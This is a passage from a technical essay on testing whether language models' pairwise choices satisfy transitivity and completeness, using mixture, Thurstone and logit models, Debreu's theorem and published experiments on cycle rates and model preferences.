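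Neither the mixture model nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. For example, if P(x,y) = 0.6, P(y,z) = 0.6 and P(x,z) = 0.4, weak stochastic transitivity fails because P(x,z) is below one half. But the triangle inequality holds, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is between 0 and 1. The model could produce these probabilities by using the ranking x, y, z 40 per cent of the time and each of the rankings y, z, x; z, x, y; and z, y, x 20 per cent of the time. Its majority choices would then form a cycle even though every ranking it uses is transitive, as in Condorcet's voting paradox.

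Now suppose the model picks x over y with probability 0.9, y over z with probability 0.9, and x over z with probability 0.6. The majority choices follow the ranking x, y, z, so weak stochastic transitivity holds. The triangle inequality fails because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which is greater than 1. If the choices came from a mixture of rankings, at most 10 per cent of the draws could place y above x and at most 10 per cent could place z above y. At least 80 per cent would then place x above z, but the model picks x over z only 60 per cent of the time.

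With up to five options, choice probabilities fit the mixture model exactly when they satisfy the triangle inequalities. With more options, they must also satisfy other inequalities, which are easier to understand geometrically. Each ranking can be represented as a point whose coordinates are zeros and ones, one for each pair of options. The mixtures are the weighted averages of these points, and together they fill a solid called the linear ordering polytope. A language model's choices fit the mixture model if the point given by its choice probabilities lies inside the polytope. Wasson and colleagues had seven options, which give 21 pairs and 5,040 rankings, and used a linear program to search for weights on the rankings that reproduce the 21 probabilities. Listing every ranking is impossible for 500 outcomes, but a researcher can still check triples, and a single clear violation of the triangle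 inequality refutes the mixture model.

Passing is weaker evidence than failing because, with three options, any probabilities between one third and two thirds satisfy the triangle inequality, so a model that answers almost at random will pass. Pairwise choices also don't identify the mixture of rankings. The probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 also result from using (z, x, y) 40 per cent of the time and (x, y, z), (y, x, z) and (y, z, x) 20 per cent of the time each. A researcher who finds that some mixture fits still doesn't know which rankings the model uses, or whether it uses any.

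Researchers often average a model's choice probabilities over several wordings of a prompt or over both orders of the options. If each set of probabilities lies inside the polytope, so does their average, but the average may lie inside even if none of the original sets does. Pooling can therefore hide violations of the mixture model but cannot create them. It can both hide and create violations of weak stochastic transitivity. Wasson and colleagues give the example of a model whose probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and x over z are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one context and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each context has a clear ranking, but the averages, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, form a cycle.

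Temperature can also change the result. Suppose a model answers one prompt per pair with a single letter, and at temperature 1.0 it picks x over y, y over z and z over x 60 per cent of the time each. It passes the mixture test at this temperature. At temperature 0.5, the same token scores give 69 per cent each, the left side of the triangle inequality rises to about 1.08, and the model fails. Its majority choices are cyclic at both temperatures, because changing the temperature never moves such a probability across one half. Reaching the 0.9 threshold requires a gap of at least 2.2 between the two scores at temperature 1.0, but only 1.1 at temperature 0.5.

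### Thurstone and logit models

Many studies estimate a utility for each option instead of testing for an ordering. The Thurstone model, which Mazeika and colleagues fitted to their data, gives option x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). For each choice, it draws a utility for each option from a normal distribution and picks the option with the higher draw. If the draws are independent,

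P(x,y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The logit model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option one number v(x):

P(x,y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(x) − v(y)))).

Both models satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, because P(x,y) is at least one half exactly when x's average utility, or its v, is at least as high as y's. Both are also mixture models, because each draw of utilities orders the options. The logit formula arises in the same way from draws with a different distribution.

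A language model's token scores need not be utilities, although Buchanan and Foster read them that way because the rule that converts them into probabilities resembles the logit formula. In the logit model, the utility gap between x and z must equal the gap between x and y plus the gap between y and z. The token rule uses only the gap between the scores of two letters in one prompt, so gaps from different prompts need not add up this way. If the gaps are 1 for x over y, 1 for y over z and −1 for x over z, the language model follows the token rule for every pair but still chooses in a cycle, favoring x over y, y over z and z over x.

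Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision Processes*, express the additivity of the gaps as a condition on probabilities:

P(x,y) P(y,z) P(z,x) = P(x,z) P(z,y) P(y,x).

The condition requires that, in three independent choices, the two possible cycles are equally likely. This version of the condition also covers agents that favour the status quo, and still yields a complete and transitive relation. That could help with models that favour whichever option comes first in the prompt.

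Given P(x,y) and P(y,z), each hypothesis restricts P(x,z) differently. The table includes strong stochastic transitivity, which requires P(x,z) to be at least the larger of P(x,y) and P(y,z) when both are at least one half.

| Hypothesis | P(x,z) if the other two are 0.9 | P(x,z) if the other two are 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 0.5 | at least 0.5 |
| Mixture model | at least 0.8 | at least 0.2 |
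| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 0.9 | at least 0.6 |
| One ranking, threshold 0.9 | at least 0.9 | already violated |
| Logit model | 0.988 | 0.692 |
| Thurstone model, equal variances | 0.995 | 0.694 |

### Why a good fit is weaker evidence than a test for cycles

Software that fits a logit or Thurstone model returns a utility for every option, whether or not the choices are transitive. Researchers usually check these utilities by measuring how well they predict choices, preferably ones not used for fitting. The predictions can be accurate even if no utility function represents the choices.

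Suppose 30 outcomes fall into ten groups of three. The model always prefers outcomes from better groups to those from worse groups, but its choices within each group form a cycle. Of the 435 pairs, 405 are between groups, and a ranking can predict all of them. Within each group, a ranking can match at most two of the three choices. The best ranking therefore predicts 425 of the 435 choices, or 98 per cent, even though the data contain ten cycles. A ranking that matches only one choice in each group still predicts 95 per cent. Accuracy mostly reflects the easy pairs, while cycles are most likely among options that the model finds hard to separate.

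A poor fit is also ambiguous. Suppose a language model chooses A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9, and A over C with probability 0.6. These probabilities don't fit a logit model, in which the first two would imply 0.988 for the third. But the majority choices still put A above B and B above C, and a utility function can represent that ordering. The misfit is therefore evidence only against the logit model's assumption about noise.

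Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, object that single-score models assume every cycle is noise. They test this assumption by checking strong stochastic transitivity, which must hold if each choice compares two fixed scores plus noise with the same distribution for every option. They order the options in each triple by how often they win overall, then measure how far P(x,z) falls short of the larger of P(x,y) and P(y,z). Without assuming a particular noise curve, they compare the average shortfall with what sampling error alone would produce, and they reject the single-score hypothesis in nearly all cases.

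This tests a stronger hypothesis than the existence of a ranking, and a Thurstone model with unequal variances can fail it. Let x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. The Thurstone model then gives a 92 per cent probability of choosing x over y, 58 per cent for y over z and only 65 per cent for x over z. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, even though the majority choices contain no cycle. To show that no ranking fits the majority choices, a researcher has to find a violation of weak stochastic transitivity.

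Chawla and colleagues also fit a mixture of several logit models, with some probability of a random answer, and it often predicts held-out choices better than a single logit model. But logit models and coin tosses are both mixtures of rankings, so the combined model can never violate the triangle inequality. Its better predictions show that it improves on one set of scores, but they don't show whether any mixture of rankings can reproduce the data. The polytope test checks this directly.

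The same problem arose in research on people. In *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticised a study by Kalenscher and colleagues that had scored participants on an index of intransitivity not based on a model of choice. They reclassified the participants using weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model, so that each classification referred to a specific hypothesis.

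### Debreu's theorem on stochastic choice

Debreu himself worked on choice probabilities. His paper *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* circulated in 1957 and came out in 1958. It gives conditions under which the probabilities reveal more than a ranking. As Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, states the theorem, there are two conditions besides P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1:

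1. The quadruple condition: for any options a, b, c and d, P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d).
2. Solvability: if P(a,b) ≥ q ≥ P(a,c) for some q strictly between 0 and 1, there is an option e with P(a,e) = q.

If both hold, there is a utility function u such that

P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Larger differences in utility go with larger choice probabilities. When c = d, the right-hand difference is 0 and P(c,d) is one half, so u also represents the majority choices. Davidson and Marschak, who list an additional continuity condition in their account of the theorem, say that u is unique up to a linear transformation. This makes u cardinal, meaning that we can multiply every utility by the same positive number and add a constant, but we cannot stretch one part of the scale more than another. We could then say that the difference in a model's utility between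 the kayak and the horse is larger than the difference between the horse and the storage, whereas an ordinal utility function would only rank the three.

The quadruple condition is necessary because if u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d), adding u(b) − u(c) to both sides gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). Ryan credits Dana Scott with showing that the condition is not sufficient by itself. Adding solvability makes it sufficient, but solvability is not necessary. In Ryan's example, an agent choosing between numbers from 0 to 1 picks a larger number a over a smaller number b with probability 3/4 + (a − b)/4. The function u(a) = a represents these probabilities, even though solvability fails because no pair has a probability between one half and three quarters.

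A set of options described in text cannot satisfy solvability unless every choice probability is one half. Otherwise, solvability requires a separate option for each real number q in some interval, and there are uncountably many such numbers but only countably many texts. A researcher could assume that solvability holds for an idealised continuum, such as all amounts of money, and test the quadruple condition on a sample of amounts.

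The more direct method, which Davidson and Marschak describe for finite sets, does not require solvability. With six outcomes, for example, we estimate the choice probability for each of the 15 pairs and sort the probabilities by size. Each comparison of two probabilities gives an inequality between differences in utility, and a linear program can check whether any six utilities satisfy all the inequalities. With three outcomes and no equal probabilities, strong stochastic transitivity guarantees a solution.

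Four options can fail even when every three of them pass. Suppose a model's probabilities are:

- P(a,b) = 0.7, P(b,c) = 0.6 and P(c,d) = 0.6
- P(a,c) = 0.8, P(b,d) = 0.85 and P(a,d) = 0.9

The majority ranking is a, b, c, d, and every triple satisfies strong stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. An ordinary utility function can represent this ranking, but no utility function has differences that match the order of the choice probabilities. Because P(a,b) > P(c,d), the utility gap between a and b would have to be larger than the gap between c and d. Adding the gap between b and c to both would make the gap between a and c larger than the gap between b and d. P(a,c) should then exceed P(b,d), but it is lower.

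To detect this failure, the researcher has to distinguish a choice probability of 0.8 from one of 0.85. With sampled answers, the researcher would have to ask each question about 460 times for the difference to reach two standard errors. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked each question ten times.

Choices that always go the same way cause a deeper problem. Suppose someone always picks six cents over five, and always picks thousands of dollars over nothing. Both choices have probability 1, so the theorem would make the two differences in utility equal, which Davidson and Marschak call absurd. They suggested leaving out probabilities of 0 and 1 but did not work out the axioms this would need. The problem remains for language models, even though token probabilities are rarely exactly 0 or 1. A model may pick 5.01 dollars over 5 dollars with probability 0.999 because the comparison is obvious,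 and a kayak over a horse with probability 0.7. Under Debreu's theorem, the difference in utility between 5.01 and 5 dollars would then be larger than the difference between a kayak and a horse.

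## Transitivity: how often models choose in cycles

A count of cycles needs a baseline, because even a model that chose at random would often choose transitively. Three options form three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of answers. Six of these are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction. If a model decided each pair by a fair coin flip, one triple in four would be cyclic on average, so a model whose choices are transitive in 75 per cent of triples does no better than chance.

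Random answers are much less likely to rank a whole set of options than just three. Five options have 10 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and only 120 of these, about 12 per cent, form a ranking. For seven options, Wasson and colleagues calculate that only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 combinations do, or 0.24 per cent. Yet random answers about seven options typically leave about 26 of the 35 triples without a cycle.

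### Gambles designed to produce cycles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people choose in cycles when they compare gambles like these:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24 in the chance of winning, about four percentage points. Someone who ignores such a small difference will go by the prize and choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Between A and E the chances differ by 4/24, which is harder to ignore, so the same person may choose E over A and complete a cycle. Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. The chooser compares one attribute first and turns to the next only if the difference is too small to matter. *Testing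 Transitivity of Preferences Using Linked Designs* gives it as an example of a model that can account for intransitive preferences.

Tversky's conclusion remained controversial. According to *Testing for Intransitivity of Preferences Predicted by a Lexicographic Semi-Order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007), this was because his statistical analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reexamined his data along with data from later studies. They argue that violating weak stochastic transitivity does not show that a person's preferences are intransitive. They found that many of the data sets collected to demonstrate cycles fit a mixture of transitive rankings.

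People's majority choices can still cycle. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found many people who violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way an attribute-by-attribute rule predicts. Both findings can be right, because a mixture of rankings can have a cyclic majority. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, also pointed out that the mixture analysis assumes a person draws a new ranking for every choice. This is doubtful for people, because they remember their earlier answers, but a researcher can make a language model's answers independent by starting a new conversation for each question.

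Song and colleagues did this with ten Llama models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. Half were base models, which only continue a text, and half were chat or "instruct" versions, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. The researchers used three of Tversky's sets of five gambles and two sets from a later experiment. They presented each pair in both orders and in six formats, which combined two ways of writing the chance (as a fraction or a percentage) with three ways of writing the prize. They asked each question with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices.

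Each combination of language model, gamble set and format has two Bayes factors, one for weak stochastic transitivity and one for the mixture hypothesis. Only 11 of the 600 factors gave substantial evidence of a violation, ten against the mixture hypothesis and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Tversky's three sets account for five of the violations and the other two sets for six, so the gambles that had produced cycles in people did not produce more violations in the models than the other gambles did.

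A base model could have passed the test by having no preferences at all, so the results do not establish that chat training damages consistency, a possibility Song and colleagues raise when they suggest fine-tuning as a cause. The researchers pooled the two orders in which each pair of gambles was presented, so a model that always picks the first gamble appears to choose each gamble half the time. Probabilities of one half lie well inside the region that the mixture hypothesis allows. For five options, this region covers only about 5 per cent of all possible choice probabilities, so the largest possible Bayes factor is about 20, and answers near one half produce a Bayes factor close to that. The same answers are inconclusive about weak stochastic transitivity, because one half is where the majority choice flips. The base models' results consistently favoured the mixture hypothesis, as near-random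 answers would.

### Cycle rates

The best-known result on cycles in language models comes from a much longer list of 500 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues had 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models choose among these outcomes, and estimated the probability of a cycle from randomly sampled triples. The probability fell sharply as scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. It was below 1 per cent in the largest models, the newest of which date from late 2024. The fitted Thurstone utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models.

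Coin flips would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time, so a rate below 1 per cent is clear evidence that the choices have structure. The paper leaves open some details that affect how to read the trend, including whether it counts cycles among majority choices or among single sampled answers. Suppose a model follows the logit formula exactly, with P(x,y) and P(y,z) both 0.9. It has a utility function, but if we ask about each pair once, its answers will form a cycle 2 per cent of the time. A rate based on single answers would therefore fall as models became more decisive, even if their majority choices had always been transitive.

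It is also unclear which pairs entered the triples. The researchers asked about only some of the 124,750 pairs. Their fitting method has an optional last step that fills in the rest from the fitted utilities, so a triple made up entirely of filled-in pairs cannot be cyclic.

Models choose in cycles more often when the options are harder to tell apart. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), language models judged which of two long answers to the same question was better. GPT-4o's judgements were cyclic in 4.7 per cent of the tests, Llama 4's in 12.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3 per cent. The tests leave out some triples in which one answer beats both others, because these cannot form a cycle. This raises the rate expected from coin flips to at least a third, so these results can't be compared directly with rates measured over all triples.

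None of these experiments compared direct answers with reasoned ones. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without written reasoning on four axioms of expected utility theory, including transitivity. For transitivity, they built triples of options from areas such as money and morals and asked the model to compare every pair, answering "A", "B" or "Indifferent". Across model families and sizes, models complied with the axioms more often when they reasoned first. Telling a model to feel an emotion such as fear or anger modestly lowered compliance.

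With the third possible answer, three pairs have 27 possible sets of answers, of which 13 are transitive, so random answers would pass 48 per cent of the time. Only two of the other 14 sets are cycles of strict preferences. The other 12 break transitivity through indifference, as in the coffee cup example.

Some of the triples are also easy to pass. One in the paper consists of telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent, which also leads to a death. A model that prefers the lie to both alternatives passes regardless of how it chooses between those two.

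Reasoning can also replace a preference with a calculation. In the paper's experiments on risk, Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched from a certain sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected winnings became larger than that sum. A model that calculates one number for each gamble and picks the gamble with the larger number cannot choose in a cycle. If that number is expected winnings, the model would rank Tversky's gambles E, D, C, B, A. This is little evidence about moral questions, where there may be no number to calculate. The reasoning also does not always determine the answer. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-8B either 20 or 30 dollars, without any emotional prompt, its reasoning ended with "So I should respond with Indifferent", but it then answered "B", the 30 dollars.

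### Why a rate below 1 per cent does not give a utility function

A single cycle rules out a utility function for the whole list. Five hundred outcomes form 20,708,500 triples, so if 1 per cent of them are cyclic, the list contains about 207,000 cycles.

A model's cycle rate can be below 1 per cent even if its choices rank only broad groups of outcomes. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into five groups of 100 and always prefers an outcome from a better group. Within a group, its answer for each pair is fixed but arbitrary, as if set by a single coin toss. About a quarter of the triples inside each group are then cyclic, which comes to about 202,000 cycles, or 0.98 per cent of all triples.

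Wasson and colleagues ran an experiment small enough to check every triple. They used seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. They wrote six blocks of seven sentences, ordered from the most to the least severe. Each sentence in a block described a violation of a different principle, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows for physical care. The model chose the worse of two violations, and saw each pair within a block in both orders, so each of the five models made 12 sets of 21 choices. The researchers turned reasoning off and read the choice probabilities from the token scores, which avoided sampling error.

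Of the 60 sets, 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, 8 had a ranking that the model followed with a probability of at least 0.9 for every pair, and 13 fitted a mixture of rankings. The paper also lists the triples that violated weak stochastic transitivity in each failed set, and the last column gives their total.

| Model | Weak test (of 12) | 0.9 test (of 12) | Mixture test (of 12) | Cyclic triples (of 420) |
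|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 (0.5%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 (1.0%) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 (2.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 (2.4%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 (3.3%) |

Only 39 of the 2,100 triples (1.9 per cent) are cyclic, but they make 40 per cent of the sets fail. About 0.5 per cent of GPT-5.2's triples and just under 1 per cent of DeepSeek's are cyclic, yet the models' choices fail to rank the principles in two and three of their 12 sets each, respectively. Random answers would pass the weak test in about one set in 400, so the 60 per cent pass rate is far above chance.

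### Measuring the distance from a ranking

A cycle rate is the chance that a model's choices among three options drawn at random from a particular list form a cycle. It is more useful for comparing models on the same list than for comparing lists, because it depends on how many easy comparisons a list contains. If we add an asteroid strike to a list of small gifts, every new triple contains two comparisons that almost any model will get right, and the rate falls.

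A more direct measure is the smallest number of answers we would have to change to get a ranking. In Wasson and colleagues' experiment, 15 of the 24 sets that failed contain only one cyclic triple, so changing one of the 21 answers in each of those sets would give a ranking.

The number of cycles is a poor guide to how many answers we would have to change to remove them all. If we start with a perfect ranking of 500 outcomes and reverse only the answer about the best and the worst, we create 498 cycles, one with each outcome in between. About 207,000 cycles could therefore come from fewer than 500 reversed answers out of 124,750. In the example with five groups of 100, no answer belongs to more than 98 cycles, so we would have to change more than 2,000 answers.

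How firmly the model makes each choice also matters. If it picks x over y and y over z 95 per cent of the time, but z over x only 51 per cent of the time, a tiny change in that last probability turns the cycle into a ranking. If it makes all three choices 95 per cent of the time, no small change would remove the cycle. We can measure a cycle's firmness by how far the probability of its weakest choice is above 50 per cent.

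If a model chooses one option from every pair, its choices divide the options into ranked groups. Each option in a higher group beats every option in a lower one, and cycles occur only within groups. The group sizes therefore measure how fine a ranking the choices support. A utility function can rank nearly everything if the largest group has three members, but the ranking is coarse if it has 100. A single mistake can greatly change this measure, since reversing the choice between the best and worst of 500 outcomes in a ranking without cycles puts all 500 into one group. A researcher should therefore report the group sizes together with the number of answers that would have to change to remove all cycles.

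Economists have similar measures for someone who divides a budget between goods. Andrews describes the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how far the budgets would have to shrink before the choices stopped contradicting each other. A value of 1 means no shrinking, though the index can equal 1 even when there is a contradiction. In a 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in each of four kinds of decision. Andrews also discusses indices of how much money someone could extract from the chooser. These are positive exactly when there is a contradiction, but they can jump after a small change in the choices.

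### When averages form a ranking

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 choice probabilities for every pair of principles before running the tests. Four of the five models then passed both the weak test and the mixture test. Gemini passed the mixture test even though none of its 12 sets had. The four models' rankings were almost the same, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study also ranked these two as the worst and the least bad.

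Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact and write that the averaged rankings match none of the models' individual sets. Their tables confirm this for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as the one it gave in the fourth block, in both orders. The averaged rankings may also not be rankings of principles, since the sentences about physical harm described more severe violations than those about disloyalty in every block.

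How far this counts against other studies depends on what they average. Wasson and colleagues averaged over blocks and orders together. Averaging over blocks mixes answers to different questions, because the options differ between blocks. For example, throwing rocks at cows and hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler both violate physical care, but a consistent judge could rank one above an act of disloyalty and the other below it.

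Averaging over the two orders of the same pair is easier to defend. Suppose the score of x exceeds that of y by d, and that coming first adds b to an option's score. The model then picks x with probability σ(d + b) when x is first and σ(d − b) when y is first, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The average of these probabilities is above one half exactly when d is positive, however large b is. With d = 0.2 and b = 1, the probabilities are 0.77 and 0.31, and their average is 0.54. The average therefore shows which option the model would favour if order had no effect, while a single order doesn't show this reliably.

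Mazeika and colleagues averaged choices over both orders of the options, which made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models. So the artifact is a smaller concern for their results than for a study that pools different scenarios. But the averages still don't show how a model chooses in any single conversation. For example, a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent between the two.

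The remedy is to also test each combination of wording and order separately. Chawla and colleagues compared 50 items of each kind, such as jokes or the populations of cities, using four wordings and both orders. They repeated their test of strong stochastic transitivity within a single wording and order, and every model still failed on every kind of item, so averaging did not create those violations.

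### Telling the causes of a cycle apart

A cycle can arise from noise between nearly equal options, from the position of the options in the prompt, from a mixture of rankings, or from a rule that compares different attributes in different pairs. These causes produce different patterns of choices, so a researcher can test for most of them with a few more questions.

If three options are tied, sampled answers will form a cycle a quarter of the time, but the direction will vary. The chance that the next round of questions repeats a cycle in the same direction is one in eight, and the chance that the next four rounds all do is one in 4,096. A cycle that keeps coming back in the same direction is therefore very unlikely to be sampling noise. Reading the probabilities from the token scores removes sampling noise, but if all three probabilities are close to one half, a trivial change in the wording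 may still break the cycle.

Swapping the order of the options tests for position bias. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) found a strong positional bias alongside poor transitivity in the leading models of that time, and the problem persists. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order, the ranking or the list of violations changed in 26 of 30 comparisons, and in 8 of them the weak test gave a different result. In the first block, Grok ranked violations of liberty worst and disloyalty least bad. In the reversed order it ranked them the other way round, and this was the only one of its 12 sets to pass the 0.9 test.

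Whether position bias produces cycles depends on the order in which the researcher lists the options in each pair. *LFQA-HP-1M* illustrates its test with the pairs A and B, B and C, and C and A. A judge that always picks the first answer would choose in a cycle and look irrational. In the sample questions of Tak and colleagues, the pairs are the lie and the truth, silence and the truth, and the lie and silence. A model with the same bias would look consistent here, ranking the lie first, silence second and the truth third.

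Some cycles persist when the order of the two options is swapped. In the second block of Wasson and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both judged interrupting a mayor's speech to be worse than telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog. They judged this insult worse than a former general's public vow never to buy American products, and the vow worse than interrupting the mayor. Both models made these choices in both orders, so neither sampling noise nor a simple preference for one position explains the cycle. The cycle could still reflect a near-tie, which the choice probabilities would show.

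The probabilities can also rule out a mixture of rankings, in which the model draws a ranking for each answer. By the triangle inequality, the three probabilities in a cycle can then add up to at most 2. Chawla and colleagues favour the mixture explanation and give an example from a test in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture could produce this cycle if the first two preferences were weak enough. However, the low pass rate on the mixture test in Wasson and colleagues' experiment suggests that mixtures are not a general explanation for cycles, at least in models that answer without reasoning.

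The people in the car scenario differ in age, sex and occupation, so the model might also decide some pairs by occupation and others by age. A researcher can test this as Tversky did, by constructing options that change gradually on one attribute while a second attribute changes the other way. The rule predicts which options will form a cycle and in which direction. It also predicts that the cycle will disappear when the options differ on only one attribute. Cycles caused by noise would have no particular direction, and the direction of cycles caused by position bias would depend on how the pairs are laid out.

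## Completeness: indifference, incomparability and forced answers

A model that must reply "A" or "B" picks one option from every pair, so its answers can contain cycles but can never leave a pair unranked. Danan's *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* describes the same difficulty with people. If we assume that someone's preferences are complete, choosing x over y reveals that they consider x at least as good as y. Without that assumption, they may have chosen x only because they had to choose something.

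Suppose three models each pick a kayak over a horse about half the time. The first is indifferent between them. The second slightly prefers the kayak, but by too little to show up in a few dozen answers. The third has a preferential gap, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. The three sets of answers look the same, and repeating the question only gives a more precise estimate of how often each model picks the kayak.

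Forced answers can also turn incomplete preferences into a cycle of choices. Suppose a model prefers a kayak plus 100 dollars to the kayak alone, but cannot rank either of them against the horse. These preferences are transitive, but if the model settles unranked pairs arbitrarily, it may choose the kayak alone over the horse and the horse over the kayak plus 100 dollars, which completes a cycle. If it tosses a coin instead, its choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, because the kayak alone ties with the horse and the horse ties with the kayak plus 100 dollars, but the kayak alone never beats the kayak plus 100 dollars.

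Mandler's *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Intransitivity of Choice* (2005) separates an agent's judgements about what is better from the preferences that an observer infers from its choices. Incomplete judgements alone can make the choices intransitive. Some of the cycles in language models' answers may arise this way, but counting cycles cannot show how many.

### What gets called incompleteness

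Four things can look like a missing preference. The simplest is an answer that isn't one of the options. Buchanan and Foster define their completeness index as the probability that the model's next token is one of the option labels. Ten of their 12 models scored above 0.96. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758, so about a quarter of its probability went to other tokens, but its transitivity score was 1.000. The index measures whether a model keeps to the answer format. A model may, for instance, start its reply with an asterisk for bold type and still be able to rank the options. A model that prints "A" regardless of the options would get a completeness score of 1.

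A refusal is different, because the model can follow the format but declines to answer the question. It may do so because its training discourages it from ranking human lives, or because the question does not seem to apply to it. In the test by Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-8B leaned towards "Indifferent" between 20 and 30 dollars, giving as its reason that an AI cannot receive money. When the choice was between 100 dollars today and 105 dollars tomorrow, its reasoning was that the answer depended on an unstated interest rate, and it then answered "Indifferent". So even a model that explicitly reports indifference may not be indifferent between the options. People also sometimes put off a choice because neither option is good enough, although they know which one is better.

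An agent that is indifferent between two options ranks them as equal, which is consistent with completeness. Completeness fails only when the agent has a preferential gap, meaning it neither prefers one option nor ranks them as equal. We can test for the difference by slightly improving one option, since an indifferent agent will then choose it, whereas an agent with a gap may not.

### The small-improvement test

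Suppose an agent shows no preference between options A and B, and let A+ be A with a small addition, so that the agent strictly prefers A+ to A. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, it must prefer A+ to B. Since A+ ≿ A and A ≿ B, transitivity gives A+ ≿ B. If B ≿ A+ were also true, then A ≿ B and B ≿ A+ would give A ≿ A+, so the agent would not strictly prefer A+ to A. If the agent instead finds A and B incomparable, it may have no preference between A+ and B either.

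With choice probabilities, the test is a matter of degree. In the logit model, the log-odds of choosing x over y, log(P(x,y)/P(y,x)), equal the difference in utility between x and y. If P(A,B) is one half, A and B have the same utility, and improving A to A+ by 0.2 on this scale raises the probability only to P(A+,B) = 0.55. If the agent has a gap and tosses a coin, P(A+,B) stays at 0.5. The difference between 0.55 and 0.5 reaches two standard errors only after about 400 answers. With ten answers, the standard error is 16 percentage points, so the absence of a shift is no evidence of a gap.

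A larger addition makes the predicted shift easier to see, but it can also produce a preference when the original options were incomparable. A model that cannot rank the kayak against the horse may still prefer the kayak plus a million dollars to the horse.

Estimating the addition's value from the model's choices between A+ and A usually overstates it. A language model might pick the kayak with 100 dollars over the kayak alone 99.9 per cent of the time, because the comparison is obvious. If the kayak and the horse are tied, the logit model then implies that the language model will also pick the kayak with 100 dollars over the horse 99.9 per cent of the time. Even a language model with a complete ranking would fail this prediction if its choices between a kayak and a horse were noisier than its choices between two kayaks.

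The way the model's choices change with money is a better guide. We can vary the sum that comes with the kayak, from one where the model nearly always picks the horse to one where it nearly always picks the kayak. If utility is proportional to money and the noise is logit, the probability of picking the kayak changes fastest around one half. The range of sums that moves it from 40 to 60 per cent is then only 18 per cent as wide as the range that moves it from 10 to 90 per cent, however noisy the choices are. With a gap, the probability stays level over a wide range of sums and changes at the edges.

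The other explanation for a plateau is that the chooser fails to notice small differences, like the coffee drinker who cannot taste one grain of sugar. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, define a relation in which x is strictly better than y only if its utility is higher by more than a threshold δ. Suppose δ is 1, and A, B and A+ have utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1.5. The chooser then notices only that A+ is better than A, which is the same pattern that an agent with a gap shows.

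A further improvement can settle this. If A++ is noticeably better than A+, its utility is more than 2δ above A's. B's utility is at most δ above A's, so A++ must be noticeably better than B. If an agent still has no preference between A++ and B, it does not have one utility function with one threshold. It could have a larger threshold for unlike options than for similar ones, and then its choices over the tested range would match those of an agent with a gap.

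### Decisiveness and order effects

Published tests of completeness in language models mostly use indirect measures. Mazeika and colleagues use a model's average confidence in its choices, across both orders of the options, as a proxy for completeness. They find that confidence rises with model size and interpret this as emerging completeness, though they note that the preferences could still be random arrangements.

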